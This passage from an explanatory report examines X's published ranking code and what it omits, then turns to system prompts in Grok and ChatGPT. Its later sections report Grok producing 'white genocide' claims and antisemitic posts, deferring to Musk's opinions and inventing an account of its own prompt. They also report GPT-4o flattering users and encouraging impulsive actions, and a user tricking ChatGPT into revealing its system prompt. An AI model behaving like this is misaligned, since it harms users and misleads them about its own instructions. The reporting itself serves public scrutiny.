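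The code does support a narrower criticism of the design. In March 2023, Twitter's ranking formula rewarded predicted conversation and had no term for accuracy. A false post with many predicted replies and few predicted reports would have ranked well. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, would need X's settings from the weeks after Southport to establish how often that happened then. Amnesty has urged Ofcom to request those settings.

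### Whether different weights would help

Li and Gao used a simulation to study whether X could reduce the spread of posts from unreliable sources by changing the weights, or whether the weighted sum itself was the problem. Nobody outside the company can rerun X's feed with a different formula, so they built a simplified version using 40 million posts about the 2024 US election.

The researchers labelled posts by the websites they linked to. A post counted as low-credibility if all its recognised links led to sites on a list of unreliable sources, and as high-credibility if they all led to mainstream news outlets on another list. Only 2.2 per cent of the posts received either label. The study therefore measures the reputation of sources, not the truth of individual claims, and it misses false rumours in posts without links.

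The simulation then worked in four steps:

1. A neural network with the same general design as Twitter's estimated the probabilities of a reply, repost, like and quote from 18 features of the account, the post and the time of day.
2. A scoring rule turned the probabilities into one number. The baseline used the 2023 weights, with a weight of 2 for quotes because the published list had none.
3. The simulator gave each post exposure in proportion to its score. A post with the median score received about 101 exposures and one with twice that score about 202, spread over 24 hours.
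4. Random draws converted exposure into replies, reposts, likes and quotes. Li and Gao adjusted these draws so that most posts received no engagement and a few received a great deal, as in the real data.

They made these adjustments once, under the baseline rule, and then changed only the scoring, so any difference in the results came from the rule. The simulated totals were close to the real ones. Among 18,884 labelled posts, those from low-credibility sources received 22.1 per cent of simulated exposure and 20.6 per cent of actual views.

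The average low-credibility post in that sample received about a third as many real views as the average high-credibility post. The algorithmic advantage Li and Gao describe is that unreliable sources get more exposure than they would under a stricter rule, not more than mainstream news gets.

Li and Gao classify likes and reposts as quick reactions, and replies and quotes as thoughtful ones. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33 per cent of engagement on low-credibility posts and 46 per cent on high-credibility ones. In a weighted sum, quick reactions can always make up for missing replies. With the 2023 weights, a rise of 27 percentage points in the probability of a like offsets a drop of one percentage point in the probability of a reply, however unlikely a reply is.

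Changing the weights alters that exchange rate but doesn't remove it. In the simulation, re-weighting did little to reduce exposure to low-credibility posts and sometimes increased it. Li and Gao tested X's August 2026 weights as well as alternatives, one of which halved the reply weight.

What did help was a rule that holds a post back until the model expects enough thoughtful engagement. The version Li and Gao recommend multiplies the ordinary score by a gate:

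*S* = *S*ₐ × σ((*T* − θ) / *s*)

*S*ₐ is the ordinary weighted sum, and *T* is the part that comes from replies and quotes. The platform chooses the threshold θ and a scale *s*, which sets how sharply the gate opens. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when *T* equals θ.

Two invented posts show the difference. Post C has probabilities of 0.20 for a like, 0.05 for a repost and 0.002 for a reply. Post D has probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.01 for the same actions. With the 2023 weights, C scores 0.177 and D scores 0.170. The example then adds a gate with a threshold of 0.08 and a scale of 0.02.

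| Post | Score from likes and reposts | Score from replies | Ordinary score | Gate | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.150 | 0.027 | 0.177 | 0.07 | 0.012 |
| D | 0.035 | 0.135 | 0.170 | 0.94 | 0.160 |

A reply weight of 15 would also put D ahead, but C could regain its lead with a few more expected likes. With the gate, C would score only 0.038 even if the viewer were certain to like it.

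Li and Gao report that the gate moved exposure away from low-credibility posts without reducing exposure to mainstream news or total engagement. The pattern held in 46 further checks, including one that used a transformer instead of the original type of network. These results are good evidence that the form of the rule matters in their model. However, X's real feed differs from the model in ways that could change the size of the effect.

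The simulation's network did not predict reports, mutes or blocks, so the simulation can't show the effect of changing X's largest negative weights. It also scored each post once, whereas X scores each post separately for every viewer. Simulated users did not adapt to the new rule, but real users might start ending every post with a question to attract replies.

How to classify replies is also disputed. Amnesty treats a high reply weight as rewarding heated argument, while Li and Gao treat it as rewarding careful thought. Li and Gao found that low-credibility posts drew a smaller share of replies during a period that included the riots, which counts against Amnesty's reasoning. But those posts were about a US election, and the figures don't show whether the replies were civil, so a false post that provoked hundreds of angry corrections could still pass the gate easily.

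### Evidence from real feeds

Studies that observe the feed in use don't need to know the weights, because they measure whatever ranking X was running at the time. Several have found patterns that nobody could read directly from the formula. Li and Gao's review cites Huszár and colleagues (2022), who found that Twitter's ranking amplified right-leaning politics, and Milli and colleagues (2025), who found that it amplified divisive posts that users said they did not want.

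The formula contains no term for political opinion. A political slant could still arise if the model predicted more replies or shares for one side's posts, or if the system selected more of them as candidates for the feed. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* notes that conservatives accused Twitter of limiting their reach under its former chief executive Jack Dorsey, and that Musk's critics now accuse him of favouring his own views. The absence of a rule for or against a party would not settle either accusation.

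A randomised experiment published in 2026 assigned about 5,000 X users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed in 2023. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one shifted towards more conservative positions on some issues, while moving in the other direction had no comparable effect. Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence that the feed affects opinion than view counts could be.

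The experiment took place in the same year as the first release of the weights, so the published list is a better guide to its conditions than to those of the 2024 riots. But the experiment can't isolate the effect of the weights, because switching feeds also changes which posts are considered and the predictions made about them. To isolate that effect, the study would have had to compare feeds that differed only in their weights.

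Behavioural results go out of date as well. Epstein and colleagues' study of 715 users appeared in PNAS in August 2026 and is the subject of Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, replied that the setting had since changed. A later change would not make the study wrong about the feed its participants saw, but it would limit how much the findings apply to the current feed.

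Outsiders can't check such a reply against the public record, because X published no ranking weights between the revised list of 2023 and the one of August 2026. They could repeat the study on the current feed. A different result would be consistent with Bier's reply, but it would not show that the setting caused the change, since X might have retrained the model in the meantime.

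## What X's released code leaves out

The code that X published before August 2026 lacked more than the ranking weights. Bekavac and Mayer set out to list everything that the running feed depends on but the release doesn't contain. They studied X's older repository after a September 2025 update, when it had about 615,000 lines of code across dozens of services. Their audit doesn't cover the separate, rewritten repository that X opened in January 2026.

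### Tracing the feed backwards

Reading 615,000 lines in order isn't practical, and even a complete reading would miss the values and prompts that X keeps elsewhere. Bekavac and Mayer instead started from the finished timeline and worked back to whatever produced it, in five steps:

1. List the components that X describes as live or recently changed, such as the Grok integration.
2. Find the code that assembles the timeline and follow its connections to each of those components.
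3. Check that the live pipeline can reach the component, and set it aside if nothing calls it.
4. Trace every signal the component uses to its source, until the trail ends inside the repository or at something X has not released.
5. Assign the component one of the four inspectability classes, and record every missing item as a dead-end.

They used X's help pages and staff posts only to decide where to look, and checked every claim about the code against the code itself. X released the 2025 update as a single commit (one recorded set of changes) that added 65,319 lines and removed 3,195, so they could see exactly what was new.

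The third step prevented a mistake about three older pipelines that X left in the repository when it rebuilt the feed in 2025. Their files refer to 36 parameters that the 2025 code doesn't define, so the parameters look like dead ends. But the July 2023 version defined all 36, and the new feed never calls these files. Some of the parameters belonged to filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and links. An auditor who skipped this step could have accused X of hiding the settings of a filter it no longer ran.

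The check has a limit of its own. It follows the pipelines that the released code registers, and X may run different ones.

### One reply on its way to a reader

Bekavac and Mayer illustrate the method with a reply by an author who pays for X's blue checkmark, shown to someone who doesn't follow that author. The reply competes with about 1,700 other candidates.

| Stage | What happens to the reply | What an outsider can't see |
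|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | A service merges posts from about 35 sources outside the viewer's network | Which sources are on, and how many posts each supplies |
| First filters | The code drops duplicates, posts the viewer has seen and posts over 48 hours old | Nothing |
| Added information | Other services supply the author's checkmark status, a similarity score and, if switched on, Grok's labels | How those services work |
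| Ranking | A model called Navi predicts 15 actions; the code adds them up and applies two discounts | The model, the ranking weights and the live discounts |
| Later filters | If switched on, four filters remove posts that Grok labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence | Whether the filters are on, and how Grok decides |
| Mixing | The code combines the ranked posts with about 20 other modules, such as advertisements | The code behind a video carousel |

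An outsider could fully explain why the reply disappeared only if one of the first filters removed it.

### Why 0.75 may not be the live value

The post gets one discount for being a reply and another for coming from outside the viewer's network. Each multiplies the score by 0.75 by default, so together they reduce it to 0.5625 of its original value.

As with the ranking weights, X can change these discounts without editing the published code. The program looks up each parameter by name in a configuration system and uses the default only if the system has no other value. The code also passes the viewer's subscription status to that system, so X could set different values for viewers who pay.

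Suppose the reply scores 0.16 before the discounts and a competing post from a followed account scores 0.10. With the defaults, the reply falls to 0.09 and ranks below the other post. If X had set both discounts to 0.9, the reply would score about 0.13 and rank above it. An auditor who has the code and both original scores still can't tell which post the viewer saw first.

An optional feature could make the ranking weights vary even more by multiplying each one by a random factor that changes with the user and the day. It is off by default, but its setting in the live system is another production value missing from the released code.

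An auditor can learn little from seeing that a model is off by default. With the default settings in the September 2025 code, Navi scored every post and Phoenix, the newer ranking model, was off. Four months later, X published a new repository built around Phoenix. X may have switched models in between, or Phoenix may already have been scoring posts for some users when the older code came out.

### The thirteen dead-ends

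Of the 13 dead-ends, the ranking model probably matters most. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of authors with a blue checkmark by fixed numbers, which anyone could read and criticise. Those multipliers were gone by 2025, but the model still received the author's checkmark status as an input and could raise or lower a score because of it. To measure the effect, a researcher would have to run the model on matched posts and change only the checkmark, as the reporters in Rotterdam did with gender.

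The released code also leaves out the production values of the 30 ranking weights and the switches that turn whole components on or off. Without them, an auditor can tell which actions X predicts but not which ones raise a post's ranking.

Several other omissions concern Grok, which can attach 13 annotations to each post, including labels for spam, low quality and political leaning. X released neither the prompts for these annotations nor their definitions. A label's name is poor evidence of what it covers. For example, Bekavac and Mayer mention Meta's AI agent Muse, whose "safety blocklist" includes the websites of the New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press.

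The political label also shows that a feature can exist without affecting the feed. According to a comment in the code, X uses the label only for metrics, and Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, discount or model input that contradicts this. But the code can log how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts each viewer received, along with the viewer's ID. This logging is off by default, and the released code doesn't reveal whether X has turned it on or what other systems do with the counts.

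Readers of the 2023 release were less careful with similar labels, such as "author_is_elon" and "author_is_democrat". Anil Dash, chief executive of the software company Glitch, told Fortune (2023) that the labels could look nefarious to a layman but that the reality was probably boring.

X also keeps an internal list of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into the feed. The released code includes these routes, all switched off by default, but not the criteria for adding a post to the list.

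Bekavac and Mayer place the ranking model and Grok's labels, which have the most influence on what people see, in the two least inspectable classes. They conclude the same about the components that filter and rank posts in general, which is slightly too broad, because they classify the 48-hour limit as fully visible and the ranking weights as missing only their values.

They also suggest remedies. X could publish its production values, mark the code that no longer runs, and update the repository whenever the live system changes. Releasing Grok's prompts would let auditors see what X asks the model to look for. But even with the prompts and the model, an auditor who relabelled a post might get different labels. X stores one set of labels per post, so explaining a past decision would require the stored labels.

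### What X released in 2026

Musk promised in March 2023 that outsiders would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users", which is a fair test for each release. The first release fell well short because, as CSMaP pointed out, it omitted or abstracted key parameters, feature sets and model weights.

| Release | What X added | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
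| September 2025, older repository | A rebuilt "For You" pipeline and code for using Grok's labels | The 13 items in the audit |
| January 2026, new repository | A much smaller codebase built around Phoenix | Ranking weights, the trained model and its training data |
| May 2026 | A pipeline that outsiders can run, and code for content analysis, advertising and finding candidates | Ranking weights |
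| August 2026 | Ranking weights, filters and more of the ranking system | The production version of Phoenix and Grok's prompts |

Social Media Today reports that X never updated the 2023 code, but Bekavac and Mayer found two substantive updates, in July 2023 and September 2025. Musk had promised much more frequent updates.

The January release had about 100 files and just under 10,000 lines, according to AlternativeTo's *X open sources Grok-based For You recommendation algorithm under Apache-2.0 license*. It is smaller than the older repository but not necessarily less complete, since the older one also served search, notifications and other parts of the site. But the release didn't include the trained model that does the ranking. Musk had promised all the code that decides which ordinary posts and advertisements X recommends, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Opens The Black Box*.

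Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) collected the main objections. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the code "redacted" and said it gave the false impression that outsiders could use it for auditing. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz who simulates social networks, said he had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needed. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University wanted the training data, because a model trained on biased data could be biased whatever its code looked like.

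The 2023 system already used predictions to rank posts, although Lazzaroni also said that it had ranked them by their actual likes and replies. X's bigger change was to remove many of the hand-written features and rules around the prediction model.

Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, argued in a statement published by the institute that this change could hide political bias. In his view, Musk no longer needs a preference written into the code if the model has learned that anger keeps people on the platform. This is plausible, but testing it would require access to the model or observations of real feeds.

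In May, X replaced separate programs for finding and ranking posts with one that does both, according to the release notes in xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026). The August release made the codebase 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

Lazzaroni's objection still partly applies. The released version of Phoenix has only a few transformer layers and takes up about three gigabytes. According to Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability*, X says in its documentation that production uses a larger model but doesn't say how much larger. Outsiders can use the small model to learn how the ranking works and check that the code runs, but they can't assume it would rank two particular posts in the same order as the live system. The August release therefore doesn't meet Musk's own test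 either.

### Exemptions from spam detection

The August code also contains a system for detecting coordinated reply spam, in which several accounts post unwanted replies in the same thread. Clayton Bax, who publishes as Onyx Digital Intelligence, describes the system's rules in *Demoted, but not labelled*. He is a single blogger, but he names the files and the exact commit, so others can check each rule.

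Before calling a language model, the system decides whether to examine a reply at all. According to Bax, it skips the reply in any of these cases:

- The author who started the thread has fewer than 1,000 followers.
- The thread is less than two levels deep.
- The person replying has a high internal reputation score, or the grey badge that X gives to governments, officials and multilateral organisations.
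- The reply comes from Grok or a related account, Gork.

If the reply passes, the model reads the thread and flags suspicious posts. The system then applies three hand-written checks, discarding the result if the newest reply isn't among the flagged posts, if the thread's author has already replied to that account, or if the model flagged only one post. Otherwise, the system gives the flagged replies a ranking score of zero and normally applies a label that can limit their visibility.

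These checks seem to conflict with X's claim that it has removed every hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system. Bax accepts that the claim may refer only to the ranking model. But an auditor who took it literally might not have looked for a follower threshold.

Suppose a group of accounts posts the same spam under two long threads, one started by someone with 999 followers and the other by someone with 1,000. The detector ignores the first thread and examines the second. A tester who only sampled outputs would have trouble finding this rule, because they would have to post spam under many threads and vary the follower counts of the threads' authors. Few testers would think to do that when studying how X treats the people who reply. They also couldn't give a test account a government badge. In the code, the threshold and the exemption are each written out in a few lines.

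The threshold is a policy choice as well as a practical one, because it gives people with small followings less protection from coordinated spam. X's practical reasons were that few people would see spam in the skipped threads, which the code records as having a "low blast radius", and that running a language model on every small thread would be expensive.

Bax's first post, *Excluded to reduce gameability*, overstates the gap when it says the system doesn't police replies under small accounts at all. His later post describes two other filters in the same file. One sends replies to another scoring system if either the thread's author or the account being replied to has more than 15,000 followers. The other apparently covers ordinary spam between smaller accounts. The exemption therefore applies to the coordinated-spam check, not to everything X does about spam.

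The name for the spam-detection follower threshold appears twice in the file, with a value of 15,000 in one filter and 1,000 in another. An auditor who searched for the name and stopped at the first result would report the wrong rule.

The released code doesn't show how often X applies these exemptions. The system counts the labels it skips and records the reason, so X should have the number, which Bax has asked for.

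### What "Under the Hood" shows

Most users will never trace a reply through several code files. Along with the August code, X introduced "Under the Hood", a settings page where people can download a list of the labels on their account and posts from the past calendar month. X presents it as a way for people to check whether the platform is limiting their reach.

Few people could use the tool at launch. According to Slashdot, users had to have posted at least 10 times in the previous month. Social Media Today reported that X was testing it with a random group of accounts at least a year old. The download is a data file rather than an explanation. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, suggested that users give the file and the source code to a language model and ask what affects their visibility.

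A label is more useful to the affected person than a published threshold, because it shows that a rule was applied to them. If X labeled risky replies, users could tell whether a reply had been restricted or had attracted little interest. But they still wouldn't know why Grok had judged the reply to be spam, and no language model can recover the reason from the code without the prompts. Where X stores the model's reasoning, it keeps only the last 500 characters, so anyone who asked for it might get only the end of an explanation.

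The bigger gap is that X can demote replies from some accounts without creating a label for the tool to display. Bax found that the labeling function skips accounts with a high reputation score or a government badge, but the next step still writes a ranking score of zero.

This should be rare on the coordinated-spam path, since the first filter normally excludes these accounts, but it could still happen if the model flagged an earlier post in the thread. The scoring system for larger accounts has no such filter. It uses Grok to rate replies from zero to three, and an exempt account that gets a zero would lose its ranking score without receiving a label.

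Bax was not in the test group and has not seen a download. He infers that the download lacks ranking scores because the released code for retrieving labels returns only labels. That is reasonable evidence, but he doesn't know whether the tool uses this code. He has promised to correct the claim if the download includes scores.

Labels can also be limited to certain countries or viewers, expire after a set time or belong to an experiment. A user who sees a label would need these details to know who couldn't see the post, and when.

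### X's reasons for publishing and for withholding

Musk argues that releasing the code lets people watch X improve a system he calls "dumb", while other large platforms publish nothing comparable. Coleman also hopes that outsiders will submit improvements. These benefits don't require a complete release, because someone can find a bug in a filter or object to a follower threshold without the production model.

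According to a comment in the code, X withheld the prompts because publishing them would make the system easier to game. This concern is reasonable because spammers who knew the instructions could adjust their wording until the model stopped flagging them.

But X has not applied this reasoning consistently. Spammers can already read in the code that a finding needs at least two flagged posts and that threads by small accounts are exempt, and both facts would help them avoid detection. The code also contains part of the text X sends to the model, including an instruction never to flag the post that started the thread. According to Engadget, X withheld the ranking weights in January "for security reasons". It published them seven months later, either because the risk had fallen or because X had decided the risk was acceptable.

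The Knight First Amendment Institute argued in 2023 that the risk of users gaming a platform is not, in principle, a reason against transparency, because platforms can detect gaming and make their systems more resistant to it. That argument is stronger for ranking weights than for spam prompts. A user who knows the weight on replies still has to persuade people to reply, whereas a spammer who knows the prompt may only need to rephrase a message. X could reduce the risk by showing the prompts to selected researchers instead of publishing them.

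### Whether the released code is the code that runs

X said in January 2026 that its new repository reflected the algorithm running in production, according to The Hans India's *Elon Musk Open-Sources X Algorithm, Calls It “Dumb”*. Outsiders had only the company's word for this. On 15 July, Musk promised to release X's entire codebase "with no exceptions" after a security review. He also said X would invite third parties to verify that the public code matched the running system, as The News International's *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'* (2026) and TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) report.

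Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, noted that X's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short. The August release, four weeks later, did not fulfil the first promise, since it covered the code that affects visibility in the "For You" feed but left out the prompts. On the second promise, no outside reviewer appears to have published a check of the running system, and Bax wrote in August that nobody outside X could do one without the production weights.

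For a convincing check, reviewers would have to build the program from the public code and compare it with the one on X's servers. They would also need the values that the configuration system was returning for every experimental group, and confirmation of which trained model was answering requests. In 2023 Musk spoke of updating the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours. At that pace, reviewers would have to repeat the check often, because a match could be out of date within days.

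Without such access, outsiders may still be able to show that some of the released code isn't running as published. For example, the code exempts government accounts from the label. If the "Under the Hood" file for one of these accounts contained the label anyway, that would suggest X was running a different rule, unless the account had received the label before it got its badge. Finding no label would be much weaker evidence that X was running the published rule, because the account may never have posted a reply that the system flagged.

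## System prompts in Grok and ChatGPT

X withholds the prompts it uses when Grok labels posts and looks for spam, but xAI, Grok's developer, has published prompts for the chatbot since May 2025. People can read them without knowing how to program. Twice in 2025, outside readers blamed a line in a chatbot's prompt for bad behaviour, and both times the developer later named a different cause.

### How a system prompt reaches the model

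Before a chatbot answers, the software around it joins the system prompt, the earlier messages and the user's new message into one text, with markers showing where each part begins. The model takes this text as its input and calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete. The system prompt influences the answer only because it is part of the input, so editing it changes later answers but not the model weights.

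Developers train their models to follow such instructions and to rank them when they conflict. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, calls this ranking a chain of command. But training doesn't guarantee that a model will follow its prompt. Suppose the imaginary bank adds a chatbot and instructs it to "be brief" and to "explain fees fully". Those instructions don't determine how long an answer about overdraft fees will be. The length depends on what the model learned about brevity and on how the customer asks, so the bank would have to try many questions to find out.

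Even the text of the prompt may vary. xAI publishes its prompts as templates, which a program fills in before each conversation. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025) reproduces the first published set, dated 16 May. The program omits the line about Grok's ability to search the web and X if a switch called "disable_search" is on. Another switch controls a passage about remembering earlier conversations. These two switches alone allow four versions of the prompt, and the template doesn't show which version a given user got. In Bekavac and Mayer's scheme, the template is parameter-dependent (class II).

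### The unauthorised change of May 2025

On 14 May 2025, the Grok account on X, which replies when users mention it, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI said someone had changed the account's prompt without authorisation early that morning. IT-Online quotes the company as saying that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic".

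xAI did not disclose who had made the change or what it said, as *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports. The only version of the wording came from Grok itself. When users asked, it replied that its prompt required it to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real" and to reflect this even in answers to unrelated questions.

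If that wording was right, an auditor who saw the prompt could have predicted the behaviour fairly well, because the prompt contained a direct order to raise one subject everywhere. But language models often make up plausible text. A model that has just mentioned South Africa in several replies could produce an instruction that explains them, even if it had never received one. The close match between the wording and the behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the wording is genuine.

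xAI had blamed an unapproved change once before. In February, users found that someone had altered Grok's answers about people who spread misinformation so that it wouldn't name Musk, according to PolitiFact. Igor Babuschkin of xAI wrote in a post he later deleted that an employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone. He added, "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason", namely that users should be able to see what xAI asks of Grok.

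After the May incident, xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to invite comments on every change. It also promised a 24-hour monitoring team and new checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review. Whoever made the change in May had bypassed the existing review, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

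Publishing the prompts was the weaker remedy for this problem. An employee who avoids an internal review is unlikely to post the new wording in a public repository, so outsiders would have seen the approved prompt while a different one was running. Outsiders knew little about the internal checks, which mattered more. In July, US lawmakers were still asking xAI what these checks were (U.S. Senate, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

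### Two explanations for the antisemitic posts

On 4 July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. That weekend, xAI added lines to the published prompt, including instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

On the morning of 8 July, Fortune (2025) reported users' complaints that Grok's answers had moved to the right. In one reply, Grok had called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Later that day, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

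The line about political incorrectness at first seemed the most likely cause. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that the behaviour appeared to stem from the weekend's update, and xAI deleted the line on the same Tuesday. At the end of the week, however, xAI published an account that blamed an old set of instructions that had never been in the public repository. The company said a change to the code that runs before the model had accidentally attached them to the bot's input.

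| | Published line | Attached instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" | "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct"; reflect the tone of the post; reply "just like a human" and be engaging |
| In use | From the weekend of 5–6 July until 8 July | From about 11 p.m. on 7 July until xAI switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m. on 8 July, Pacific time |
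| Visible to the public | Yes | No |

The times come from *Groks instructies*, an unofficial copy of xAI's statement. xAI used "ablations and experiments" to find the lines it blamed (quoted in Willison, 2025). In an ablation, testers remove one part of a system, run the same inputs again and see whether the behaviour changes.

Ablations can reveal effects that no single line suggests. In an invented example, testers run 100 hostile threads through a bot whose prompt has one line about offending people and another about matching the tone of the thread. The bot gives 30 hateful replies with both lines, three without the first, and two without the second. Most of the harm therefore requires both lines, and an auditor who tested either one alone would have found little wrong with it. xAI's statement gives no actual counts.

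xAI's explanation of how the lines worked was similar. The request to be engaging and to reflect the tone of a post led Grok to continue in the direction of the existing thread, even if the thread contained hate speech. In a friendly thread about gardening, the same request would probably have been harmless. As with the bank's threshold, the effect of the setting depended on the inputs. An auditor might well have objected to the line about offending people but would have had little reason to object to "keep it engaging".

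The timing supports xAI's account, since the published line had been in use for more than a day before the old instructions took effect. On 15 July, xAI also brought back a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers, which suggests it really didn't consider that permission the main cause. Still, the company had an interest in blaming an accident in old code rather than a line it had added deliberately. xAI also didn't say in its statement whether the published line made things worse while the old instructions were in use.

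xAI's claim that the cause was independent of the underlying language model is harder to accept. The instructions mentioned neither Hitler nor Jews, so the content of the posts must have come from the model, the threads or both. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told Michigan Public he wasn't surprised, because developers initially train such models on unfiltered text from the internet. Another model given the same instructions might have refused to continue an antisemitic thread.

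### What the repository missed

The simplest test of xAI's transparency was to check whether its published prompts contained the blamed text. The programmer Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that the line about offending people appeared nowhere in the history of those prompts. A copy of a Verge report, *xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown*, notes that the blamed lines differed from the prompts xAI had recently published and from those for its new model, Grok 4.

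Someone who checked the repository every hour on 8 July would therefore have found a real and questionable instruction, formed a reasonable theory about the posts, and missed the instructions xAI later blamed. xAI also updated the repository by hand. Willison suggested updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. That would have removed the delay between using a prompt and publishing it, but it might not have revealed the July error, because the old instructions came from code outside the prompt file.

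Grok 4 soon showed the reverse problem, a behaviour without a corresponding instruction. When users asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched for Musk's views before answering. It did not do so when asked about the best type of mango, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. The published prompt didn't mention Musk's opinions and included an instruction to seek sources representing all sides.

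Willison thought the most likely explanation was that the model had information about who built it and who owned the company. xAI's explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), was similar. When asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own and searched for what xAI or Musk had said. When asked its surname, it had also searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" meme and given that as the answer.

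xAI responded by adding a line to the prompt which begins "Responses must stem from your independent analysis". Anyone reading the repository after that could see that xAI had found a problem with borrowed opinions. Before the change, an auditor could have found it only by asking questions and reading the searches that Grok made.

### The same questions under different prompts

The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how the newspaper tested how much system prompts affected Grok's political answers. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They used xAI's API, which lets programs send text to the model, and supplied the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. If the model behind the API stayed the same, any consistent difference between two sets of answers came from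 the prompts.

One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt of 16 May, Grok said it could not answer "without neutral statistics". With the prompt of 6 July, which allowed politically incorrect claims, it said data suggested the left was associated with more violent incidents. On 11 July xAI told Grok not to trust the mainstream media blindly. Grok had recently called the number of genders "potentially infinite" but now said there were only two.

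The pattern across the questions is more convincing than any single changed answer, because a model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times passage in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025).

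The movement to the left is the most useful result for an auditor. Someone who read the new instructions and knew that Musk had complained about Grok "parroting legacy media" would have predicted a shift to the right. That prediction would have been wrong for roughly 14 of the 41 questions. The instructions don't indicate which subjects would move left.

The reporters also tested a business version that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is good evidence that the prompts caused much of the slant in the public version. The Decoder goes further and attributes the slant to deliberate editorial choices. That explanation fits the answers that moved right better than those that moved left.

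The test has the same limitation as the repository. It used prompts that outsiders knew about, and it asked questions instead of reproducing the live threads that the bot on X was answering. Replaying the published prompt from 8 July would have left out the old instructions that xAI says it attached by mistake. Opinion questions were also unlikely to trigger behaviour that depended on the tone of other people's posts.

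### Training and the flattering GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Training had made the updated model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that, as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains such models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. OpenAI weights these signals and combines them into an overall rating, much like the score of a post on X.

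The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan, and the model writes one candid answer and one flattering one. The candid answer might score higher on the main reward signal, but users might prefer the flattering one.

| Answer | Main signal | User feedback | Reward from the main signal alone | Reward with 40% of the weight on feedback |
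|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Training favours the candid answer when it uses only the main signal, but favours the flattering one once feedback has more than a third of the weight. Like hyperparameters, reward weights affect the model only through training. Their effect is spread through the model weights and does not appear in the system prompt.

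OpenAI's actual explanation was more complicated than the example. The company had combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. Its early assessment was that together they had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says more briefly that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

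Outsiders first looked for the cause of ChatGPT's flattery in its system prompt. Fortune (2025) reports that someone known as Pliny the Liberator tricked ChatGPT into revealing the prompt before and after OpenAI's first repair, and compared the two versions. The earlier one contained the sentence "Try to match the user's vibe", while the later one told the model to be direct and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, had written that the company launched with a system message that had unintended effects, which seemed to confirm that the prompt was the cause.

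Willison's *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* reports that OpenAI later said the "vibe" sentence was not the cause of the problem. Other observers reported that the sentence had been in the prompt long before the problem began. Willison's comparison showed what OpenAI had changed to fix the behaviour. To find the cause, outsiders needed to compare the prompts from before and after the 24 April update, and if those observers were right, both would have contained the sentence.

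As part of the repair, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. An instruction against flattery can reduce flattery that came from training, so the success of a prompt change is poor evidence that the prompt caused the problem. The same caution applies to the line xAI added to stop Grok 4 from looking up Musk's opinions.

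### Why OpenAI's tests missed it

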